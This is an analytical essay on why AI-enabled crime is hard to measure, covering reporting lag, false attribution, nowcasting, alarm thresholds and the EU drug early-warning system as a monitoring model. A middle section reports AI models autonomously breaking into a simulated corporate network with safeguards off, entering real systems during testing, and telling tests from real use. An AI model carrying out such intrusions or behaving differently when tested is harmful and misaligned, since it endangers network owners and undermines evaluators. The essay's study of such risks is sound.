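Some people read the thin records as a sign that AI has changed crime only a little. Hughes and colleagues argue this using evidence from criminal forums, and some of the evidence in the International AI Safety Report also supports this view. In that report, Bengio and colleagues think AI's contribution to the recent increase in theft of data and passwords looks limited and is probably secondary to other causes. They also found that AI had mostly made existing attacks faster or more numerous, and had not created new kinds. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly expects hostile groups to keep the same goals and pursue them with more speed, scale and efficiency.

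Speed and scale can do a lot of damage, but on this view governments that act on fears spend money and restrict useful tools for little return. Bengio and colleagues, for example, point out that defenders look for software flaws with the same methods as attackers, so broad restrictions on AI in cybersecurity could leave everyone less safe.

Others worry more about waiting. The term "evidence dilemma" comes from the International AI Safety Report. People often quote only the part about policymakers who wait for conclusive evidence and may leave society exposed, but the report's definition also includes the risk that those who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm.

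The United Nations' scientific panel on AI warned in July 2026 that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but may get clear evidence too late to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel's warning is not fully independent of the Safety Report, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concludes that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks.

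Much of this dispute is about costs. Suppose a precaution costs £10 million and would prevent £100 million of harm if the misuse is real. It is worth taking if the probability of misuse is above 10%. If that probability starts at 50%, finding no cases in a source with a 20% chance of detecting real misuse lowers it to 44%, so the precaution is still worth taking. If the source had a 95% chance, finding no cases would lower the probability to 5%, and the precaution would not be worth taking. If the harm were £10 billion, the threshold would be 0.1%, and the precaution would be worth taking even if the better source showed no cases.

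Two people can therefore agree about every figure and still disagree about what to do, particularly if one is thinking about bank fraud and the other about a pandemic. For bank fraud, the modest reading is currently stronger, because some of the totals would have risen if AI had caused a wave of fraud, and they fell. A late response to fraud costs money, and banks can refund some of it. For a biological attack, the record gives the modest reading almost no support, because it would look much the same whether or not that reading were true.

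The calculation assumes that the precaution works, and it leaves out the value of waiting for better evidence that is on its way. Waiting is sensible if a survey due in six months would settle the question and little harm would occur before then. It is much less sensible when offences double every six months and cases take 18 months to appear.

### Giving the lag a deadline

An obvious objection to blaming delays for missing evidence is that this explanation fits any possible figures, so it explains little. Someone who believes that voice cloning is rampant can attribute an empty table to lag, and can do the same next year.

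Anyone who explains missing cases by reporting lag should name a source and a date by which the cases should appear. The explanation also becomes less plausible over time, at a rate that can be calculated. Suppose that 90% of methods like this one eventually show up in a given source, with exponential delays averaging 18 months. Starting from even odds that the method is in use, finding no cases lowers the probability to 36% after one year, 25% after two, 18% after three and 12% after five. Someone who still puts it at 50% after three years needs a new reason.

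Official forecasts vary a good deal in how easily they could fail:

- The Five Eyes warning of June 2026 gave a rough date, months and not years, but no measure of "transform".
- The head of the NCSC spoke in November of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. If no rise comes, the prospect may still have been real.
- An assessment by the NCSC is better. It considers it almost certain that by 2027 AI tools will increase the volume of attacks on systems that lack the latest security fixes. This has a date and a direction, though no baseline figure.
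- NCSC's *Cyber chief* expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, which means by November 2028. That could clearly fail, provided that somebody settles beforehand what "AI-powered" means.

For voice cloning, someone might forecast that criminals use cloned voices in one in twenty of the frauds that start with a phone call, and that a third of victims realise it. A full Crime Survey sample would then contain about 12 such cases, and victims would have recognised the clone in about four. If interviewers asked about cloned voices from April 2027 to March 2028, ONS could publish the answer in about July 2028. If the forecast were right, the chance of the survey finding no recognised cases would be about 2%, so finding none would lower a 50% belief in the forecast to about 2%. The forecaster could still argue that fewer than a third of victims recognise a clone,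 but would have to explain why a third had seemed right in 2027.

Sceptics who say AI's effect is modest should likewise be able to name a figure that would change their mind, and say when they would expect to see it if they were wrong.

### Blaming AI without proof

The calculations so far assume that no source records a method offenders aren't using. But victims, police and journalists sometimes think AI was used when it wasn't, and when a method is rare, these mistakes can outnumber the real cases.

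Suppose 50 of 1,000 fraudulent phone calls use a cloned voice. If 60% of people who hear a clone suspect and report one, and 5% of people who hear an ordinary impostor do the same, about 78 people will report a clone, and only 30 of them will be right. If only 10 of the calls used a clone, about 56 people would report one, and six would be right. An 80% fall in cloned-voice calls would therefore reduce reports by less than a third.

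Some sources would show AI misuse whether or not it was happening. Suppose a questionnaire explains voice cloning and then asks people whether it has happened to them. If the chance that some say yes is 99% when the crime is common and 95% when it is very rare, then getting those answers would raise the probability that it is common from 50% to only 51%. Starling Bank's survey is probably close to this.

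Trends can be misread in a similar way. Bengio and colleagues quote a threat report that found a 32% rise in attacks on people's login identities in the first half of 2025 and suggested that the escalation "may reflect" attackers' use of AI. That is possible, but they point out that better detection can also raise the number of recorded attacks, and that incident reports rarely make it possible to separate the two causes. They also use a count of AI incidents kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The count has risen a great deal since 2021, but they say such databases are no substitute for systematic measurement. INTERPOL's 55% figure for Africa has a weaker basis than either the 32% figure or the OECD count.

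Seized computers, AI companies' records and the traces that a known tool leaves in a network are better evidence of AI misuse than a victim's impression. The NCSC's claim of a "marked rise" is more credible than most such claims because its investigators could name the tools.

Even proof that an offender used AI doesn't show that AI made a difference, since he might have committed the same crime without it. But Bengio and colleagues also note that some attackers would probably not have launched their attacks without AI.

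### What a capability test adds

When crime records contain no evidence of AI misuse, people often turn to tests of what AI systems can do. In a striking recent example, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an attack on Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive research. A security firm helped build the network, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences, and nobody deliberately left a way in.

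*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in all 12 of its runs. The typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, but more slowly and at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

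The 12 successes with no failures show that an AI system can break into such a network without human help. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about a quarter (22% by the exact calculation) at 95% confidence, so the model should succeed at least three times in four on this network under these conditions.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking requests. Automatic protection was running, but no human or AI defenders responded to alarms, and one standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the set-up let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was also small, had no real users and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. However, AISI thought larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve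 the models' results.

The chance of misuse depends on whether any AI can do this and, if so, whether criminals will use it. Such a test mainly helps answer the first question. Before the test, somebody might have seen a 50% chance that any AI could do this and a 20% chance that, if so, criminals would do it to a British company within a year, which makes 10% overall. The test raises the 50% to nearly 100%, so the overall figure rises to about 20%. Raising it further would require evidence about criminals, such as whether they have access to the model, know how to direct it and have easier ways to make money. The cost of $168 is a small piece of such evidence, since it removes one reason not to try.

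A test also can't show how often something happens, because its designers choose the target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the same model solved 63% of the easy challenges in a set based on real software and hardware, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "Elite" class. Neither the 100% on AISI's network nor the zero on Elite challenges shows what share of real companies an AI could break into.

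Test failures need the same careful interpretation as gaps in crime records. A model that failed all ten challenges in a test could still have a true success rate of about a quarter. Bengio and colleagues warn that testers sometimes fail to draw out what a model can do, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Such reports of missing evidence can also go out of date within weeks. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks, and that nobody had reported one carrying out a real attack from start to finish. In April AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on an easier simulated network in three of ten attempts. During the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems while companies were testing the models, mostly by simple means such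 as reusing exposed passwords. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the change since April as a rapid advance.

Claims that evidence of misuse is merely delayed need a deadline, and capability tests are most useful for setting one. Criminals who want to avoid a company's safeguards can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. AISI found in 2025 that these trailed the best models in hacking ability by six to ten months, and that the gap had since narrowed, though it cautioned that this may not hold for the latest jumps in ability. If the old gap applied to the December result, offenders would have a model this capable on their own computers between about June and October 2027. Anyone who expects a wave of unaided AI break-ins could reasonably allow the NCSC a few more months to notice it, but not a few years.

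## Designing monitoring that notices new methods early

Shortening the detection lag requires deciding what to watch, who reports it, how to label the cases, when to raise an alarm and who then acts. The European Union made these decisions for new drugs in 1997. Its system is the closest working model for criminal methods, although the comparison fails in some important ways.

### The EU's warning system for new drugs

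Ecstasy and similar drugs took European governments by surprise in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the governments agreed to share information about new drugs. Their information-sharing system now links 29 national networks (the 27 EU member states, Norway and Turkey) with the EU's police agency (Europol) and its drugs agency (EUDA).

Most new drugs are discovered when a laboratory analyses a police or customs seizure, according to EUDA's *The EU Early Warning System on new psychoactive substances (NPS)*. Laboratories also test samples from poisoned patients, drug users and online test purchases. If they find a substance that the UN drug treaties don't cover but that may be about as dangerous as the drugs they do, their country reports it to EUDA with the chemical data. EUDA checks the report and formally notifies the whole network, so that other laboratories can add the substance to their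 screening.

A single confirmed identification is enough for a notification, even without evidence that the drug is common or has hurt anyone. The agency then watches for signs of harm, and countries are supposed to speed up their reports of outbreaks and other serious events.

Later steps have legal deadlines, which EMCDDA (the agency's name until 2024) set out in its 2019 operating guidelines. If a drug may threaten the EU as a whole, the agency has five weeks to gather information and write an initial report. The European Commission then has two weeks to decide whether to request a risk assessment, which the agency must deliver within six weeks. These steps can take up to 13 weeks in all. If the Commission decides to ban the drug, member states have up to six months to change their laws.

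Countries reported 676 new drugs to the EU's drugs agency, now the EUDA, between 2005 and 2018. The agency assessed the risks of 23 of them, and the EU placed 18 under control, or about one in 38 of those reported. The agency's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) lists 50 notifications, three new controls and six alerts and advisories for 2025. The agency now monitors 1,050 substances, according to Drink and Drugs News' *NPS still being detected in Europe at a rate of one a week*.

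According to EUDA's *Interactive timeline. 25 years of the EU Early Warning System (EWS)*, the agency submitted risk assessments of four drugs in April 2003, and EU governments agreed to control them seven months later, in November. Usually nobody knows how long a drug was on sale before the first laboratory identified it, so the full detection lag is longer than these seven months.

Early detection doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *The nitazene epidemic in Estonia* reports that the country first seized a nitazene, one of a family of very strong synthetic opioids, on 11 October 2019. The seizure was 3.6 grams of isotonitazene, and the laboratory was ready for it thanks to international cooperation and reference samples. Estonia still had an epidemic. Two other nitazenes reached its market in 2022, more than two years after the first seizure, and have since become its main opioids.

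New drugs differ from new crime methods first in the evidence they leave. A laboratory can test a bag of powder, and another laboratory will get the same answer, but Ruth's phone call left nothing to test. Police can also seize a drug before anyone takes it, whereas most fraud records begin after somebody has lost money.

Chemists can also use chemical structure to tell whether two samples are the same drug, but "AI-enabled fraud" has no such clear boundary. Two competent police officers could disagree about whether it includes a scam with one AI-made profile picture. Finally, governments can respond to a new drug by banning it, but fraud is already illegal.

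The model fits better where criminals leave files behind. IC3 can identify dozens of new ransomware variants in a year partly because it has samples to compare. Fake video adverts, malicious software and recorded calls to bank call centres are also samples. A fraud laboratory could examine them, and one confirmed voice clone in a bank's recordings could lead to a notice to every other bank.

### What to watch

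Nobody can watch for every possible method, so monitors need a way to choose which ones to watch for. In the early 2000s the Home Office had a group of scientists, engineers, forensic specialists and police officers review new technologies for the crimes they might make easier. In *How to police the future* (2005), Ekblom describes the framework he devised for the group and hopes that scientists and designers will act as "scouts" who spot crime risks in their own fields.

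A list made this way will contain many methods that never catch on. That is tolerable if watching each one takes little work, and the drug agency's list of more than a thousand substances suggests that it can. A more useful restriction is to give priority to methods that could show up in at least one source. For each method, the list should record the source, the sign expected there and the date by which cases should appear.

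Staff could also make new methods easier to see by asking better questions. Ruth can't judge whether the caller used AI, but she could easily answer two other questions: "Did the voice sound like somebody you know?" and "Have you since confirmed that this person didn't call?" Staff could use the answers to count fraudulent calls in a familiar voice, whether the fraudster used software or did an impression. Investigators could then examine the few cases with a recording and estimate what share used cloned voices.

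### Who has to report

EU countries report new drugs because the law requires it. Three laws come closest to a similar duty for AI misuse.

| Law | Position in late 2026 | Who must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | In force for the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025 | The developer | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
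| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Final rule still under White House review on 10 November | Organisations in critical sectors | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment |

The AI Act's first reporting duty covers "serious incidents", meaning those that lead to a death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A second reporting duty covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules on those systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

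The AI Act wouldn't cover most fraud. Ruth's £2,400 loss would hardly count as serious harm to property, and the maker of a small voice-cloning tool doesn't have a powerful general-purpose model. The dating apps that used Claude to deceive 25,000 people are a harder case, but many of those people may have lost only a few dollars.

SB 53 has a much higher reporting threshold. Developers must report, for example, harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds. They must also report theft of a model or loss of control over one if it causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. Ordinary fraud, deepfake abuse and nearly all hacking do not meet the threshold. California's emergency services office will publish only anonymised totals, in annual reports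 that begin in 2027, and a total of zero would reveal very little about how much misuse occurred.

CIRCIA would cover much more hacking, once it applies. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a proposed rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes further consultations in June 2026. The text of the final rule was still secret that October, when the law firm Wiley published *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, and companies were contesting which organisations and incidents it should cover.

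Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). In November, the agency introduced a new form that records whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. It also records what the attackers did in a standard technical vocabulary, which should help analysts link attacks that look unrelated.

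Even when the rule takes effect, the 72 hours will start only when an organisation reasonably believes that an incident has happened, so the delay before discovery will remain. The rule will not cover households or most small firms. A company that does report may not know that an AI agent carried out the attack.

None of the three laws covers a criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computer, because no company can see what he does with the model.

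For tracking fraud, a duty to publish regular counts would be more useful than a duty to report disasters. Each large AI company could report every quarter how many accounts it closed for fraud, when the misuse in each case began, and how many staff hours it spent looking, since a bigger team finds more cases. The counts would cover only misuse that the company recognised, but unlike a handful of striking case studies, they could be compared from one quarter to the next.

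### How to label the cases

Congress had asked for a cybercrime category in the FBI's police database. The National Academies panel objected that cybercrime is too broad for a single category. It recommended a flag, a compulsory field on each incident record showing what kind of cybercrime was involved, if any, while the offence keeps its ordinary code. A fake investment website would still be recorded as fraud, and the flag would mark it as cyber-enabled. New offence categories could follow later.

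The panel said the FBI should first press police forces to use the existing codes for hacking and identity theft, clarify the two unreliable computer markers, and work with the companies that make police record software, so that officers produce the data in the course of their normal work. The panel recognised that police chiefs dislike new categories, because they sharply increase recorded crime and add to unsolved cases. It suggested a separate outcome code for cybercrimes, so that nobody would blame a local force for failing to catch a hacker abroad.

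The flag would not identify AI use. The panel only advised reviewing the categories and examples regularly to cover new technologies such as AI. Counting AI cases therefore requires adding an AI flag, creating a new category or searching the text of existing reports.

| | Speed | Cost | Comparability over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag on existing offences | Months, once software changes | Moderate, since staff must complete it for every report | Old totals are unaffected, but the flag's own count rises as staff learn to use it |
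| New offence category | Years | High, with new rules, software and training | Moves cases out of old categories, so both series break |
| Search of free-text reports | Days or weeks | Low, plus the cost of reading samples | Can cover past years, but victims' vocabulary changes |

Searching free text is the obvious place to start, because analysts can do it without permission to change a form and can include records written before anyone thought to look for the method. The danger is that they see only cases that match their search terms.

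Suppose a reporting centre has 350,000 reports, and a search for phrases about cloned voices finds 300. Staff read them all and judge 210 to be real cases. They then read a random 1,000 of the other reports and find two more. That implies the search missed about 700 cases and found fewer than a quarter of the total. But because this estimate rests on only two cases, the true number missed could be anywhere from about 85 to 2,500. To narrow that range, staff would have to read many thousands of reports, or use software to pick out the reports most likely to be real cases first.

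Once a search shows that a method appears in more than a few isolated cases, a flag is worth adding because it makes staff ask about the method in every case. A new category makes sense much later, if at all, when the method needs its own legal treatment or has become so common that the old category is no longer very informative. An agency that creates one should code a year's cases under both systems so that users can link the old series to the new.

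The panel also wanted the American survey supplements to run more often. Interviewers asked about identity theft in 2018 and 2021, and the 2021 results came out in October 2023, so a method that appeared in early 2019 could not have shown up in the results for almost five years. Annual rounds with the same processing time would have cut that delay to just under three years. Most of the remaining delay is the time between interviews and publication, so faster processing would help at least as much as another round.

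The panel also suggested reviving a survey of businesses that the Bureau of Justice Statistics ran once, in 2006. Such a survey could pick up business email compromise, which household surveys miss.

At least 13 federal agencies collect cybercrime data without shared definitions, according to *Report Calls for Creation of National Information Clearinghouse for Cybercrime Data* (Fuller, 2025). The panel behind the report concluded that the country needs a clearinghouse to gather and compare these figures and work out why they differ. The clearinghouse might also let victims complain only to IC3, which would pass their cases into the police database. Fuller's news release presents the clearinghouse as a recommendation to federal agencies, but the panel did not formally recommend it or name an agency to run it, because it did not want to impose a large cost that nobody had agreed to fund. That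 caution is understandable, but it means no agency is responsible for the most useful idea in the panel's advice.

### Correcting for late reports

Nowcasting estimates the true recent count by correcting for reports that have not yet arrived. Suppose a reporting centre counts cases by the quarter in which the offence happened. In the past, 40% of cases had arrived by the first count, 70% a quarter later, 90% after another quarter, and all of them after that. Dividing each count by the share of cases that has usually arrived by that point gives the corrected number.

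| Quarter of the offence | Reports so far | Share normally in by now | Corrected count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oldest | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| Second | 90 | 90% | 100 |
| Third | 84 | 70% | 120 |
| Latest | 60 | 40% | 150 |

The corrected counts have nearly doubled in nine months, although the method appears to be down by a third from its peak in the raw counts.

The corrections for recent quarters are also the least certain. Chance could easily move the 60 reports up or down by 15, and dividing by 0.4 magnifies that error, so the corrected figure could be anywhere from about 112 to 188. The rise from 80 over the whole period is convincing, but the rise since the third quarter, when the figure was 120, could still be chance.

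The method also fails if delays change. Suppose the centre's better website has sped up reporting, and 60% of the latest cases are already in. The true count is then 100, a fall from the third quarter, but the correction still gives 150. If victims are taking longer to notice the crime and only 30% of cases are in, the true count is 200. To guard against this, analysts can recalculate the shares every quarter from the newest data and watch for changes in how quickly reports come in during the first few weeks.

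Epidemiologists have long corrected for reporting delays. They did so during the AIDS epidemic, when diagnoses took months or years to reach national registers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Germany's public health institute published nowcasts, which estimate current case numbers before all the reports have arrived. Insurers make similar estimates of losses that have occurred but that policyholders have not yet reported.

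Avanzi, Tan, Taylor and Wong (2023) applied the insurers' approach to cyber incidents in *On the Evolution of Data Breach Reporting Patterns and Frequency in the United States*, using the breach notices that companies must file in eight states. They found that reporting delays were getting longer, so an estimate based on the old, shorter delays would have understated the number of recent breaches. After they corrected for late notices, the number of breaches was fairly stable before 2020 and rose afterwards.

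Nobody knows the usual delays for a new method. Analysts would have to start with the delays for a similar crime, perhaps investment fraud for fake trading videos, and replace them as data on the new method arrived. Nowcasting also doesn't account for cases that victims never report.

### When to raise an alarm

A sensitive alarm detects new methods early but often goes off by mistake. Suppose an agency watches 50 methods, and each normally gets about four reports a month that turn out to be mistakes or coincidences. One method begins to spread. It adds one real report a month at first, and that number doubles every six months. The table shows what happens if the agency raises an alarm whenever a method reaches a given number of reports in a month.

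| Reports needed for an alarm | False alarms a year, across 50 methods | Month in which the alarm for the spreading method is more likely than not to have sounded | Real reports a month by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 31 | 5th | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10th | 2.8 |
| 12 | About one every two years | 15th | 5.0 |

Each step up in the threshold removes most of the false alarms but delays detection by about five months. If the source records one offence in 40, as in the earlier illustration, the highest threshold would trigger an alarm when about 200 offences were occurring each month, and the lowest at about 63.

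The best rule depends on what an alarm leads to. If every alarm led to a public warning, 31 false alarms a year would soon teach people to ignore the warnings. But if an analyst only has to read eight or nine reports per alarm, 31 false alarms involve fewer than 300 reports, or a few days' work. The agency can therefore use the low threshold to start a quick check and issue a warning only if the check finds something. The drug system works much like this, with a notification for every new substance and a full risk assessment for only one in 30.

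The calculation assumes that the background stays at four reports a month. News stories about cloned voices could suddenly double that number and set off the alarm even if crime had not increased. Reading the reports is the best protection against such false alarms, because an analyst can see whether victims are describing what happened to them or repeating what they saw in the news.

### Testing on past methods

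An agency can test its alarm rules on methods whose history it already knows. Business email compromise is a good candidate because IC3 has complaints dating back to 2009 but tracked the scam separately only from October 2013. Testers could run a rule month by month over the old complaints to see when it would have raised an alarm. An alarm in early 2011, for example, would have come more than two years before separate tracking began.

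Hindsight can easily bias such a test. Nobody in 2009 used the name "business email compromise", so a search for it would find nothing in the early complaints, but someone who designed a search after reading the later warnings would be using knowledge that analysts lacked at the time. The testers should search for things an analyst could have thought of then, such as a change to a supplier's bank details. They should also use the data as they stood in each month, without later reports or relabelling.

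The past methods that come to mind are mostly the ones that grew. Testing a rule on those alone would show how often it catches a real wave but not how often it raises a false alarm, so testers also need methods that failed to spread. Dark AI chatbots would be a useful example for testing a rule that counts forum mentions. They were heavily discussed but seem to have helped few criminals, so an alarm for them should count as false.

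A monitoring rule that catches all five past methods in a test could still miss almost half of future ones, because a rule that catches 55% of methods on average would catch all five about one time in 20.

### Who acts

In the drug system, a network alert requires immediate attention, whereas an advisory may not, and recipients know which one they have received. Fraud monitoring would need the same clarity. Since there is nothing to ban, it would also need an agreed action for each organisation that could help.

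To counter scams that use cloned voices, banks could ask a customer who is about to make an unusual payment whether they have rung the relative back on a known number. Phone companies could look for patterns in the calls, makers of voice software could search their records for the accounts involved, and the police could warn the public. Each of these measures has drawbacks, so each organisation should decide beforehand how much evidence it needs before acting. A bank might add a question after a single confirmed case but delay payments only after dozens.

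Estonia's laboratory succeeded at detection in 2019, but the finding achieved little. An alarm sent to an agency with no power over banks or phone networks would probably achieve as little.

Public warnings can also teach a method to people who had not thought of it. The European Union acknowledges in the drug agency's founding regulation that communicating with the wider public can have unintended effects, and suggests that the agency consider sending its reports to scientists and civil society groups. Under the 2019 guidelines, nobody may publish the network's alerts without the agency's permission. Fraud monitors could similarly give banks and phone companies the technical details first, then tell the public only what a potential victim needs to know.
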